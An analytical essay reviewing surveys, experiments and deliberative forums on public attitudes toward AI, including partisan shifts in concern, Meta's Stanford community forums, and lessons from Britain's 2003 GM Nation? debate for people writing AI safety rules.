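Most people have opinions about AI without knowing how it works, as they did about nanotechnology in the 2000s. *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (Battiston, Boffa and colleagues, 2026) reports a late 2024 survey of 11,418 adults in the United States, Germany and Italy. One question asked how large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, work. The options were prediction techniques (the correct answer), a fixed set of rules, or a form of intelligence that replicates the human brain. Only 24% answered correctly, even though a right answer could earn them 50 cents. Random guessing would have produced about 33%, so some people must have held a mistaken belief rather than guessed.

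### Better-informed people take sides more often

Dreksler and colleagues report the results of a May 2023 YouGov poll that asked British adults how well they understood issues around AI and whether they were optimistic or pessimistic about its effects.

| Self-rated understanding | Optimistic | Pessimistic | Neither or unsure | Net |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A great deal | 40% | 43% | 17% | −3 |
| A fair amount | 27% | 37% | 36% | −10 |
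| Not very much | 15% | 35% | 50% | −20 |
| Not at all | 5% | 28% | 67% | −23 |

As people claim more understanding of AI, the pessimistic share in this table rises from 28% to 43% and the optimistic share from 5% to 40%, because fewer people stay in the middle. The people who claim the most understanding are the most evenly divided. A campaigner could cite either increase to argue that understanding AI makes people more pessimistic or more optimistic.

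Dreksler and colleagues infer that as people learn more, they move from the middle to optimism somewhat more often than to pessimism. But the poll compared different people at one time and relied on their own ratings of how much they understood. People with strong opinions may claim more understanding, as opponents of GM food did, which could produce the same results even if nobody had learned anything.

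Work experience is a less subjective measure, and it shows a similar pattern. In March 2026, YouGov asked Americans whether they were concerned that "a technology" would end the human race. Among people who had ever worked in the technology industry, 43% were concerned, 51% were not, and 6% were undecided. Among all adults, 41% were concerned, 45% were not, and 14% were undecided. However, many technology workers know little about AI, and the question did not mention AI.

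Other studies in Dreksler and colleagues' review link knowledge to more favourable views of AI in general. In Zhang and Dafoe's 2018 survey, 58% of Americans with computer science or programming experience supported developing AI, compared with 31% of those without. In a 2022 global survey, people who knew more about AI, by their own account or by an objective measure, were more likely to see its benefits.

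The pattern changes when the question is about a particular use of AI. In a survey of more than 4,000 British adults in late 2022, people who were more aware of AI's use in facial recognition were less likely to think that its benefits outweighed their concerns. For health care, education and science, people who were more aware had a more favourable view. Americans more familiar with AI were more supportive of autonomous vehicles and surgery, but not of autonomous weapons. A well-informed person may well be optimistic about AI as a whole but more worried than others about facial recognition.

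In apparent contrast, Tully, Longoni and Appel (2025) found that people with lower AI literacy were usually more receptive to AI. The researchers attribute this to awe, because AI seems more magical to people who don't know how it works. But receptive people can still be concerned about AI, since the apparent magic that makes someone eager to try a chatbot can also frighten them.

Using AI is another possible sign of knowledge, but users differ from non-users in age, education and politics. In another March 2026 poll, YouGov (2026) found that 73% of adults under 30 had used AI, compared with 52% of those aged 65 and over. In Rethink Priorities' April 2023 poll, the oldest respondents were the least likely to think AI might cause extinction. A survey from that period could therefore find users more worried about extinction than non-users just because the users were younger. To rule this out,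 a pollster would have to compare users and non-users of the same age.

How a survey defines an AI user can change the result. In YouGov's poll, 71% of people who called themselves very liberal had ever used AI, compared with 61% of the very conservative. But only 18% of the very liberal used it regularly, compared with 28% of the very conservative. Counting only regular users, rather than everyone who has tried AI, therefore makes the group of users more conservative.

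### AI students and the public

*What governs attitudes toward artificial intelligence adoption and governance?* (O’Shaughnessy, Schiff and colleagues, 2023) compared the public with people who had studied AI, using surveys of 3,524 American adults and 425 master's students in spring 2021. The students had just finished a graduate course on AI, and most had jobs in computing, although only 12% worked directly on AI. The table shows how much higher the students' average answers were than the public's on five-point scales.

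| Statement | Students' average minus the public's |
|---|---|
| AI will benefit me | +1.04 |
| AI will benefit society | +0.82 |
| AI should be used | +1.17 |
| AI should be carefully managed | +0.28 |
| The government should regulate AI | No clear difference |

The students liked AI much more than the public did, yet they wanted at least as much control over it. They also distinguished more sharply between uses. They were far more likely than the public to expect driverless cars to benefit society (by 1.29 points), but slightly less likely to expect the same of systems that recommend news and products (by 0.16 points). They were much more likely to want government regulation of autonomous weapons and of software that predicts where crimes will occur.

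The course probably does not explain all of these differences. The students were 81% male, and 97% had analytical jobs, compared with 25% of the public. They were also younger, richer, more liberal and less suspicious of technology. Members of the public with these characteristics also tended to view AI more favourably.

O'Shaughnessy and colleagues also measured four values among the public: individualism, egalitarianism, aversion to risk, and scepticism about technology. Their full model accounted for 26% of the variation in whether people expected AI to benefit society, and 11% when they removed the paths from these values to people's views of AI. Some of this predictive power is close to circular, since people who agreed with one of the statements measuring scepticism, "I am worried about where all this technology is leading", were already partly giving a view of AI.

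The results for individualism and egalitarianism are more informative because these values are central to cultural cognition and usually predict opposing views of technological risks. For AI, both values were associated with expecting more personal benefit. O'Shaughnessy and colleagues suggest that egalitarians may have hoped automated systems would weaken unfair hierarchies. The two groups that had divided over climate change were not opposed to each other on AI in 2021.

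O'Shaughnessy and colleagues describe the relationship between values and views as similar among the students and the public. If knowing more about AI made people better at defending their group's position, values should have predicted the students' views more strongly. With only 425 students, however, the researchers could easily have missed a modest difference, and both surveys came before ChatGPT.

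### What a politician's statement changes

Battiston and colleagues' survey, which tested knowledge of language models, also included an experiment. Randomly chosen respondents read a statement by a fictitious politician, while the rest read nothing. The politician promised higher productivity and new jobs in an optimistic version, warned of fewer jobs and worse conditions in a pessimistic one, and did both in a balanced one. In each version, the politician ended by promising policies that fit the message. Readers had to answer questions about the text correctly before they could continue.

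Among respondents who read none of the statements, 64% wanted politicians to intervene on AI and automation, and 45% were willing to sign one of three petitions on Change.org. The table shows how many percentage points each statement added to or subtracted from these figures.

| Statement | Wanted politicians to intervene | Mentioned job losses when giving reasons | Willing to sign a petition |
|---|---|---|---|
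| Optimistic | −2.6 | −2.9 | −3.0 |
| Balanced | +4.0 | +5.5 | −3.5 |
| Pessimistic | +6.7 | +12.1 | +0.8, within chance |

People who read the pessimistic statement were more likely to want the government to act, but no more willing to act themselves. The balanced statement also made people more likely to want the government to act, yet less willing to sign.

The paper's subtitle, *Politicizing AI Reduces Mobilization Potential*, is too broad for these results. Only two of the three statements reduced willingness to sign, and the exception was the warning, which is the most like what a campaign against AI risks would publish. When each country is considered separately, the reductions were clear only in the United States, at about five points each, although the differences between countries were small enough to be due to chance.

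Willingness to sign is also a weak measure of action. About 43% of the whole sample said they would sign, but only about 3% did when the survey offered a link at the end. Battiston and colleagues could not match the signatures to the statements people had read, so the experiment cannot show whether any statement changed how many people signed.

In the nanotechnology experiment, balanced information pushed people with different values apart. In this experiment, people mostly moved away from their starting positions. The drop in demand for intervention after the optimistic statement came entirely from pessimists, and the increase in concern about jobs after the other two statements came mostly from optimists. This looks like persuasion rather than polarisation, but the measure of concern may exaggerate the pattern. The researchers recorded only whether people mentioned job losses, so they could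 not detect an increase in concern among pessimists who would have mentioned them anyway.

The statements' effects did not differ clearly between people who knew how language models work and people who did not, or between people on the political left and right. Given the sample size, this is good evidence against a large difference of either kind. But one question with three options is a crude test of knowledge, and some of the 24% who answered correctly were probably guessing.

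All three statements, including the optimistic one, slightly increased support for constraints on big technology companies, redistribution and education. Briefly thinking about AI may also have made people a little keener on government action, whichever side the politician took.

None of these effects on policy views remained when 2,991 of the participants answered a second survey about two months later. Polls taken just after a frightening or reassuring news story may therefore measure a reaction that will have faded by the time a legislature votes. A real campaign would repeat its message, however, and repeated exposure could have a different effect.

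### News articles, headlines and human-like language

Longer texts can have clearer effects. In a May 2024 experiment, one group of Americans read a mock news article of about 400 words on AI's benefits for jobs, health care, public safety and education. A second group read one on its risks in the same areas, and a third read neither. Participants then rated whether AI's benefits outweighed its risks on a scale from 1 to 7. The favourable article moved the average 0.24 points towards benefits, and the critical one moved it 0.67 points towards risks. The critical article also increased support for federal regulation by 0.21 points, while the favourable one did not detectably reduce it.

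As in Battiston and colleagues' experiment, the negative text had the larger effect. People may give more weight to bad news, but the critical article may also have been better written. With only one article on each side, the study can't separate the two explanations. The researchers removed anyone who spent less than 30 seconds on an article, but this test didn't apply to people given no article, so the groups may also have differed in patience. Nobody read both articles, although people are likely to come across both arguments in ordinary life.

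Information about one risk could also make people less concerned about another. Some people who work on present problems, such as biased algorithms, fear that talk of extinction distracts from those problems. Neuroscience News' *People Worry More About Today’s AI Harms Than Future Catastrophes* describes how Emma Hoes, Fabrizio Gilardi and their colleagues at the University of Zurich tested this in three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and the United Kingdom. Participants saw headlines about AI's catastrophic risks, immediate harms or benefits.

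Headlines about catastrophe made people more concerned about catastrophe without making them less concerned about immediate harms, which worried them much more throughout. This is strong evidence against the idea that people have a fixed amount of worry and use it up on extinction. But while a survey respondent can tick "very concerned" for every risk on a list, newspapers have limited front-page space and legislatures have limited time, so extinction stories could still crowd out other problems in both, even if no reader becomes less worried about bias.

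Critics also object to describing AI as if it were a person, because they expect this to mislead people about what AI can do. Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* They recruited American adults through Prolific, 815 of whom passed a reading test. Most read seven or eight pages of ordinary articles about language models or recommendation systems, in one of two versions. One version referred to how the models "think and make the decisions they do", and the other to "the mechanisms behind them". Everyone answered questions about AI before and after reading.

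The choice of language made little or no difference. Hou and colleagues calculated Bayes factors, which show how many times better one hypothesis predicts the data than another. On 12 of 13 measures, including loss of human control and AI's effect on society, the results favoured the hypothesis that the two versions had the same effect, and the thirteenth was inconclusive. There could still be a small effect, or one that builds up over years of reading about models that "think".

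A separate group of 97 people read articles warning of catastrophic risks from AI. Afterwards they had a worse opinion of AI's effect on society (with a Bayes factor of about 147,000 for a real change) and less confidence in safety testing (a factor of 37). The testing result is less secure than it looks because Hou and colleagues asked different questions about testing before and after the articles, always in the same order, so the second set may have drawn more sceptical answers. The question about society was the same both times.

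The evidence was inconclusive on whether these articles made people more worried about losing control of AI. The questions on that subject changed between the two surveys, and 97 people may have been too few for a clear answer.

### A Harvard audience before and after a talk

In March 2026 Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gave a 13-minute talk at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book he co-wrote. He then discussed objections with the physicist Greg Kestin and took questions. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares report that the audience's median estimate of the risk of extinction or permanent disempowerment rose from 50% to 70%.

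The mean rose less than the median, from 50.5% to 56.9%. Of the 89 people who answered both surveys, 29 raised their estimate, six lowered it and 54 did not change it. The median rose by 20 points because people chose from ranges, and 50% and 70% are the midpoints of neighbouring ranges. The median is the 45th of the 89 answers, so it moves up a whole range once 45 people choose that range or a higher one, even if only a few of them changed their answers.

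The effect depended on how much people had already heard about the subject.

| Familiarity with the arguments | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

The groups had similar estimates before the talk, so their starting points do not explain why the newcomers' estimates changed more. The others may have already heard the arguments and taken them into account. But the 20% of experts who lowered their estimates were only two people. The survey also asked about familiarity after the talk, and the talk may have changed how much people thought they had known beforehand.

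The audience was also very unlike the public. Before the talk, 93% agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. In a July 2023 national poll with the same wording, 70% of voters agreed, and in a 2024 survey of 273 Harvard undergraduates, about 40% did. People who attend a talk on extinction from AI are probably more open to its argument than those who don't. Another 40 people answered the first survey but not the second, and if sceptics were more likely to leave early, the average would have risen without anyone being persuaded.

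There was also no comparison group that heard a different talk. Some people may have given higher estimates because they knew what the speaker hoped for, although their answers were anonymous. After an hour with a persuasive advocate, some interested newcomers raised their estimates, but the results don't show how a random sample of Americans would respond to the same talk, or to an equally able speaker who argued that the risk is small.

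### Republicans and Democrats change places

Republicans used to be more worried about AI than Democrats. In Pew's November 2021 survey, 45% of Republicans and 31% of Democrats were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life. According to Tech Brew's *Republicans and Democrats agree on one thing* (2025), the gap was still about 15 points in 2023. Pew Research Center's *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* reports that it had closed by June 2025, when 50% of Republicans and 51% of Democrats were more concerned than excited.

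In 2026, polls began to show Democrats as more worried than Republicans. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports a September poll in which 53% of Democrats, 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious. The table also includes results from other polls, some of which compared liberals with conservatives instead of Democrats with Republicans.

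| Opinion | Date | Democrats or liberals | Republicans or conservatives | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More concerned than excited about AI | November 2021 | 31% | 45% | −14 |
| Concerned that AI will end humanity (by ideology) | 2023 | 42% | 45% | −3 |
| More concerned than excited about AI | June 2025 | 51% | 50% | +1 |
| Concerned that a technology will end humanity | March 2026 | 46% | 37% | +9 |
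| Concerned that AI will end humanity (by ideology) | September 2026 | 61% | 44% | +17 |
| AI is developing too fast | September 2026 | 76% | 54% | +22 |
| The risks of AI are very serious | September 2026 | 53% | 29% | +24 |

The questions differ, so the last column can't be read as a single trend. The 29% of Republicans includes only those who consider the risks "very serious", not those who consider them fairly serious. The best evidence of a change over time is YouGov's result on AI ending humanity. The difference between liberals and conservatives went from −3 to +17 points, almost entirely because liberals became more concerned.

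Clearer Thinking surveyed people about 16 concerns over AI and found no significant link between political alignment and overall concern. Its statistical model, which also included characteristics such as gender and spirituality, explained only 8% of the variation. These results may be compatible with YouGov's, because a score that combines many concerns can hide differences on individual ones. Conservatives in Clearer Thinking's survey, for example, were slightly less worried about inequality and discrimination. Also, even when the gap between parties is large, most of the variation in concern is within each party. In YouGov's September poll, nearly half of Democrats did not call the risks very serious, while nearly three in ten Republicans did.

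Opinion of AI companies seems to have divided as well. The Washington Times (2026) reports that Democrats and Republicans viewed these companies about equally in 2024, according to the Axios Harris poll, but that Democrats now have "almost no favorable view" of them. That is hard to reconcile with the article's other finding that 35% of Democrats and 44% of Republicans said their opinion of AI had become more positive over the past year. People can come to like AI more while thinking less of the companies that make it, but this nine-point gap is much smaller than "almost no favorable view" suggests.

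The Washington Times connects the shift to the new administration, which has promoted AI and reversed earlier federal oversight. The timing fits that explanation. So does the finding in Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026) that Democrats have become more doubtful than Republicans about the government's ability to regulate AI. Confidence in regulation may depend partly on which party would do the regulating.

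Deeply held values change slowly, so they are a less convincing explanation for a gap that reversed within five years. Voters may instead be following their party's leaders, as respondents did when YouGov told them which party wanted to repeal an imaginary law. But AI itself also changed in that time, from something many people associated with recognising pictures to chatbots that threaten office jobs, and the two parties' voters may have reacted differently to the change.

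Greater concern about AI doesn't always mean greater support for regulating it. In a January 2023 Monmouth University poll that Dreksler and colleagues cite, 55% of Democrats but only 36% of Republicans favoured a federal agency for AI, even though Republicans were still the more worried party. Some Republicans may have feared AI but also distrusted a new federal agency.

### Does the party gap grow with knowledge?

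No result here shows that the party gap over AI is wider among people who know more. The party figures cover each party as a whole, so the gap could be large among well-informed people and small among everyone else, or the reverse.

The closest tests found no such pattern. Battiston and colleagues found that neither knowledge nor ideology clearly changed how people responded to political statements. In the 2023 British poll, the people who claimed the most understanding were the most evenly split between optimism and pessimism, but the parties hardly differed. Among Conservative supporters, 18% were optimistic and 39% were pessimistic, compared with 20% and 35% of Labour supporters. Something other than party probably explains most of the division among people who said they understood AI best.

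But all of this evidence comes from 2024 or earlier, before Democrats and Republicans had clearly moved apart on AI. On climate change, greater knowledge went with greater partisan division after the parties had taken opposing positions. AI may be at an earlier stage of the same process, or the partisan gap may close again when the presidency changes hands.

A pollster could test this now by giving people a quiz on AI and fitting a model such as:

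concern = b₀ + b₁ × knowledge + b₂ × party + b₃ × (knowledge × party) + error

If party is 1 for Democrats and 0 for Republicans, b₃ is how much the gap in worry between them changes with each extra quiz point. A positive b₃ would mean Democrats become more worried relative to Republicans as knowledge increases. The pollster would also need to control for age and education, which are linked to both AI use and politics.

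An ordinary poll would struggle to detect a difference in the party gap in concern between well-informed and poorly informed people unless that difference was large. Suppose 2,000 people divide equally into well-informed and poorly informed Democrats and Republicans, with 500 in each group. The margin of error for the difference between the two party gaps is 1.96 × √(4 × 0.25/500), or about 8.8 points. If the gap were 20 points among the poorly informed and 26 among the well informed, the poll would probably miss the difference. Reducing the margin to four points would take nearly 10,000 people. Even then, finding a wider gap among the well informed would only show that informed partisans disagree more. To learn whether information widens the gap, researchers would have to teach a random half of each party how AI works and measure everyone's concern again some months later.

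## What people say about AI after reading and discussion

Most people who answer a poll about AI spend a few seconds on each question. A deliberative poll is meant to show what they would say after a weekend of reading about AI and discussing it. Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab, which James Fishkin directs, has run several on AI, most in partnership with technology companies.

The organisers survey a random sample of the public. Participants then receive a briefing with arguments for and against each proposal, discuss the proposals in small moderated groups, and agree on questions for a panel of experts with competing views. After several rounds, they answer the original survey again. Unlike people who only read an article in an experiment, they can ask questions and hear each other's objections.

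A good design also has a control group, which answers both surveys but takes no part in the event. People's answers can change because of the news, or because they have had time to think about the first survey, and the control group shows by how much. If T is the participants' average answer and C the control group's, in surveys 1 and 2, then:

effect of deliberation = (T₂ − T₁) − (C₂ − C₁)

The participants' second answers, given after reading and discussion, estimate what the public would think if it were better informed. An ordinary poll estimates what the public thinks now, so the two can differ without either being wrong.

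### Meta's forum on chatbots

*Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, 2024) reports on a deliberative poll that Meta held with the Stanford lab in October 2023. Over one weekend, 1,545 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States discussed how AI chatbots should behave, with separate discussions for each country. Another 1,108 people formed the control groups. The discussions took place by video on a platform that managed the speaking queue and prompted people who had not spoken.

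One proposal was that chatbots should use people's past conversations to improve their experience, even without telling them. Before the event, 44% of the American participants supported this and 36% opposed it. Afterwards, 34% supported it and 52% opposed it. The table shows average ratings of this proposal, from 0 (strongly oppose) to 10 (strongly support).

| Country | Participants | Control group | Effect of deliberation |
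|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 5.11 → 4.15 | 5.14 → 4.77 | −0.60 |
| Brazil | 5.08 → 4.02 | 5.75 → 5.85 | −1.15 |
| Spain | 5.04 → 4.34 | 5.07 → 4.85 | −0.49 |
| Germany | 4.14 → 3.23 | 4.43 → 3.98 | −0.46, within chance |

(Rounding accounts for differences of 0.01.) Participants in all four countries turned against the proposal, but the control groups, who had no discussion, also moved against it, by more than a third as much as participants in the United States and about half as much in Germany. Without control groups, the organisers would have credited the whole change to the event.

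Most opinions did not move this much. Chang and colleagues compared participants with the control group on 36 proposals in each of four countries. Of these 144 comparisons, 30 showed a statistically significant effect, while chance alone would produce about seven. In the United States, only four of the 36 did, while chance would produce about two. Chang and colleagues argue that the unchanged opinions matter too, because participants kept them after hearing the counterarguments.

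Some of the apparent changes of mind came from people who previously had no opinion. Among German participants, the share who agreed that chatbots meant for information should give predictable answers rose from 63% to 75%. The share who disagreed barely changed, but the share who didn't know fell from 14% to 3%. Discussion may have helped these people form a view, as one would hope if many answers to ordinary polls are non-attitudes. But people who spend a weekend discussing something may also feel that they ought to have a view.

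Participants also became more positive about AI in general. The share who thought it had a positive impact rose from 50% to 54% in the United States and from 66% to 75% in Spain. The comparison with the control group covers only the policy proposals, so these increases may not be due to the discussions. More participants had tried a chatbot by the end (71% of Americans, up from 60%), which may have made some of them more positive.

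Participants were also only somewhat better informed after the event. The briefing contained the answers to all five questions in a knowledge quiz, yet only 37% of American participants then picked the accurate definition of how chatbots work, up from 30%. The share who correctly identified what it means for a chatbot to "hallucinate" rose more, from 34% to 50%.

### Who came, and who chose the questions

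Chang and colleagues go too far when they call the participants "highly representative" and say the results apply to each country's general population. YouGov recruited from its opt-in panels, so even the people it interviewed were not a random sample. Of the 16,344 people interviewed, 5,476 were interested in taking part. The organisers invited 3,974 of those and put the other 1,502 in the control group. In the end, 1,545 people took part, about 9% of everyone interviewed.

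YouGov weighted the results, but weighting can't correct for participants' interest in spending a weekend discussing chatbots. Chang and colleagues compared participants with the control group to check that participants had typical opinions. But everyone in the control group had also said they were interested, so the comparison can't show whether participants resembled the two-thirds of people who weren't interested.

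The two groups still did not fully match. In Germany, they differed significantly on 13 of the 36 proposals before the event, compared with about two expected by chance. On ten of those 13, the control group's average was nearer the middle of the scale. One possible explanation is that the control group included more careless respondents, who can rush through two surveys but are unlikely to attend a weekend of video calls.

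A larger problem is that 74% of the control group answered the second survey, while only 39% of the people invited to the event came. Those who came may have been the people most likely to change their minds anyway. The organisers could have avoided this by also surveying the people who stayed away, and comparing everyone they invited with the whole control group. The result would no longer depend on who chose to come, but the effect would look smaller, because an average change of 0.6 among the 39% who came is about 0.23 across everyone invited.

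Another common objection to deliberation is that people may give way to confident speakers or to the majority. Participants in a deliberative poll don't have to reach agreement, which should reduce this pressure. The results also don't suggest that everyone simply converged. Gaps between chatbot users and non-users generally narrowed, but the gap between Brazilian men and women on whether chatbots should be humanlike grew from 7 to 14 points. A better test would be to assign people to small groups at random and see whether members of the same group ended up closer in their views to each other than to everyone else.

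There is little sign that Meta, the sponsor, slanted the answers. An advisory committee vetted the briefing and supplied many of the experts, and participants were hostile to the secret use of their conversations, an unfavorable result for a company that makes chatbots. The choice of questions is a more serious concern. Participants discussed whether chatbots should be humanlike, tell offensive jokes or have romantic conversations. The discussions started from the premise that companies would build chatbots, and the agenda did not include extinction or a pause in AI development.

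Meta's *Leading the Way in Governance Innovation With Community Forums on AI* (2024) describes the forums' purpose as gathering public feedback to complement what the company hears from experts. When asked about using the results, a company representative told Democracy Technologies that "the commitment is very real". Neither statement obliges Meta to adopt anything the participants supported.

Later forums have dealt with some of these problems. In November 2025, 503 people in the United States and India discussed AI agents, systems that plan and act on a user's behalf. According to the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI*, the partners were Cohere, Meta, Oracle, PayPal, DoorDash and Microsoft, and outside groups such as the Center for Democracy and Technology vetted the briefing. Involving six companies makes it harder for any one to steer the event, but all six have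 an interest in people accepting AI agents. Participants were wary of using agents for high-risk medical or financial tasks, but were more open to it with safeguards such as user approval before the agent completes an action. Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* lists the same findings.

*A National Deliberation on AI Policies* describes a deliberative poll the lab had held a month earlier, in which participants discussed the proposals in Colorado's AI act, including what the developers and users of decision-making algorithms should be legally responsible for. Opinions on these proposals are much closer to what legislators need to know than opinions on the ideal personality of a chatbot. But deliberation takes a lot of time and money per person, so samples tend to be small. This poll had 202 participants from across the country and 52 from Colorado. Even if the 52 were a perfect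 random sample, the margin of error would be 13.6 percentage points.

### A citizens' panel at the time of the AI Safety Summit

A citizens' panel is usually smaller still, and its members write recommendations together instead of answering a survey separately. The People's Panel on AI brought together members of the public from across England for a week in the autumn of 2023, when the British government was hosting its AI Safety Summit. Davies (2023) explains in *People's Panel on AI Bulletin 5* that members questioned experts, talked about their own experiences, attended events at the AI Fringe and followed news from the summit. Their first recommendation was a global governing body for AI.

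This shows that a group of ordinary people who spent a week on AI could agree on an ambitious idea that survey designers might never have thought to offer as an option, but not what share of the public would agree. The setting may also have influenced them, since people who have spent the week following an international summit are likely to think of international solutions. A different panel, meeting during a strike over automation, might have put jobs first. Organisers could find out how much depends on the setting and the members by running several panels separately and comparing their recommendations.

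Group pressure is also harder to rule out in a panel than in a deliberative poll, because a panel produces a joint text. Someone with doubts may accept a recommendation to avoid delaying the group, and readers of the final list can't tell reluctant consent from enthusiasm.

### "GM Nation?" and the people who didn't come to the meetings

In the summer of 2003, the British government sponsored a much larger exercise, a six-week public debate called "GM Nation?", while it was deciding whether to let farmers grow GM crops commercially. The debate's official evaluators describe it in *Difficulties in evaluating public engagement initiatives* (Rowe, Horlick-Jones and colleagues, 2005). To let the public set the agenda, organisers first held nine workshops, eight of them with people who weren't already active on the issue. They then opened the debate to anyone. An estimated 20,000 people went to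 more than 600 meetings, and organisers received over 36,500 feedback forms.

GMWatch, a group that campaigns against GM food, reports that on 54% of the forms people said GM crops should never be grown in Britain, while on 2% they found them acceptable in any circumstances. Coghlan reports in *UK public strongly rejects GM foods* that observers at the meetings counted five opponents for every person who was in favour or neutral. But the participants were self-selected, and groups opposed to GM crops, including the National Federation of Women's Institutes, had urged their members to attend.

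The industry's trade body said that "public meetings do not equal public opinion" and that a cluster analysis showed campaigners had orchestrated nearly 80% of the forms. McCarthy reports that the debate's chairman, Malcolm Grant, rejected this. Cluster analysis finds sets of similar answers, but people who feel strongly about something often answer alike without being organised. The trade body's point about public opinion doesn't depend on there being a campaign, though, because people who volunteer for a debate are unlikely to be typical.

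The organisers had expected this problem, so they recruited 77 people with a range of backgrounds as a check. The recruits met in ten groups, spent two weeks researching GM crops on their own and keeping diaries, and then met again. The evaluators also commissioned a survey by the polling firm MORI, which interviewed a quota sample of 1,363 people just after the debate, according to Ipsos' *GM Food*. Times Higher Education gives the survey's main results.

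| Who answered | How they came to take part | What they thought |
|---|---|---|
| People who returned feedback forms | Volunteered | 54% never wanted GM crops grown in Britain |
| MORI's 1,363 respondents | Quota sample | 36% were against GM food, and almost 40% were neither for nor against |
| 77 people in ten groups | Recruited to reflect the population | Mostly unsure at first, then more worried, but wanted delay rather than a ban |

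The questions differed, so the two percentages aren't directly comparable. But the evaluators concluded that the open debate had overstated the strength of opposition, and both of the other sources support that conclusion. Most volunteers also thought GM crops would not help developing countries, while the recruited groups thought the crops would help and became slightly more convinced of this over the two weeks.

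On most other matters the recruited groups moved towards the volunteers. They became more concerned about every commonly mentioned risk, particularly long-term effects on health. The organisers first took the groups as evidence that activists and the general public were not completely different audiences. According to the Open University's *The GM Nation? debate*, Scott Campbell and Ellen Townsend questioned this in *Nature*, and the organisers then put less weight on the claim and more on how the groups' views had developed.

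That development is weak evidence too. The group had only seventy-seven people, and there was no similar group that skipped the two weeks of research, so some of the change may have come from news coverage of the debate. Members also chose much of their own reading. According to the organisers' report, most relied on second-hand accounts of research, often from interested parties, and didn't check them. American students who took neutral lessons on how genetic modification works became more favourable to GM food, while these British citizens became more worried about it after their own reading. The students were younger and lived in a country with less controversy over GM food, so the reading may not explain the whole difference. But the contrast shows why the briefing matters so much, and why "informed opinion" can't mean a single answer that the public would always reach.

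### What the government did

In March 2004 the environment secretary, Margaret Beckett, told Parliament that the government agreed in principle to let farmers grow one type of GM maize commercially. FoodNavigator's *UK agrees to GM crop, in principle* (2004) reports that she cited the government's science review, which had found no scientific case for ruling out all GM crops, and that campaigners complained that the government had ignored the debate. The approval came with conditions, and later that month a minister said that nobody would grow the maize commercially before spring 2005 (Hansard, 2004).

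Even then, nobody grew GM maize in Britain. On 31 March the German company Bayer CropScience, the only one with permission to grow it there, abandoned its plans, saying government constraints had made them "economically non viable" (Times Higher Education, 2004). The company's commercial decision gave Britain roughly the delay that the recruited groups had wanted. Rowe and colleagues found that policy followed other concerns, with no clear input from the debate's results, which is a reason not to credit the debate with the constraints.

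The budget was another weakness. Many critics thought £500,000 was too little, though the government disagreed. It left nothing for an independent evaluation, which Rowe and colleagues carried out without payment. *On evaluating the GM Nation?* (Horlick-Jones, Walls and colleagues, 2006) nevertheless calls the debate an unprecedented experiment in public engagement for Britain.

### Whether the new opinions last

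The Stanford lab hopes that its forums will give companies "durable steers" on AI. To know whether opinions last, organisers have to survey participants again months later. Chang and colleagues report no survey after the one that followed the event. In Battiston and colleagues' experiment, the effects of a politician's statement about AI had disappeared after two months. A weekend of discussion may well affect people more than reading a few paragraphs, but participants go home to the same news, friends and family. A third survey of participants and the control group, six months or a year later, would cost little compared with the event.

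Even stable opinions can go out of date. In 2023 the participants considered chatbots that answered questions, and in 2025 the companies asked about agents that spend a user's money. Someone who was happy for a chatbot to remember past conversations may feel differently about an agent that acts on them.

People who did not attend the forum have not changed their minds. By the end of it, most American participants opposed letting chatbots use past conversations without telling anyone. Other Americans had read no briefing and heard no experts, and if they resembled the participants before the event, more of them still favoured the practice than opposed it. Publishing the forum's result would tell them what the participants decided without giving them the weekend of discussion that led to it.

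## What survey results can and cannot tell people who write AI safety rules

An official drafting an AI safety rule may have a poll, a report from a deliberative forum and expert advice. A single rule involves several decisions, and the weight each source deserves depends on which decision the official is making.

Suppose a rule requires an independent laboratory to test every powerful AI model before release, and bars the developer from releasing a model if the laboratory thinks it has more than a 1 in 100,000 chance per year of helping someone kill 1,000 people. Whoever writes that rule has to judge how likely such an attack is, how bad it would be, whether testing would prevent it, how much risk to accept, who should bear the costs, and who should decide.

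### Six judgements in one rule

| Judgement | Fact or value | What opinion surveys can contribute |
|---|---|---|
| How likely is the harm? | Fact | Very little, unless people are reporting harm they have experienced |
| How bad would it be? | Both | How people weigh different kinds of harm |
| Would the measure reduce it? | Fact | Little, unless the measure relies on the public's behaviour |
| How much risk is acceptable? | Value | People's priorities, but not a reliable number |
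| Who bears the costs? | Both | What people object to paying for or living with |
| Who should decide? | Value, within the law | Whom people trust |

Survey answers are least reliable on how likely a harm is. The same people put the chance of extinction from AI at 2% in one question format and 1 in 30 million in another, so a regulator can't use the public's figure in a risk calculation. The same caution applies to the Future of Life Institute's finding that two-thirds of adults saw at least a 61% chance of "significant harm to humanity" from advanced AI without proper safeguards.

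Surveys of people's experiences, unlike surveys of their opinions, can provide evidence of how common a harm is. For example, a pollster who has dealt with bogus respondents might find that 4% of a random sample report that someone tried to defraud them with a cloned voice last year. Dreksler and colleagues think surveys are especially valuable for monitoring effects of AI on society that are hard to measure in other ways.

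Experts can estimate how many people a disaster would kill, but they have no special authority on how to weigh those deaths against lost privacy or jobs. Surveys are evidence on that question. According to Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope's AI advisor call for superintelligence ban*, most respondents in the Future of Life Institute's survey called extinction and loss of control a "very good reason" not to develop superhuman AI. Someone can hold that view whatever probability they assign to either outcome.

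Whether a test would catch a dangerous model is a technical question, and the test would work no better if 90% of the public trusted it. Surveys are more relevant to a rule that relies on people reading a warning label or reporting an incident, because its success depends partly on what the public will do.

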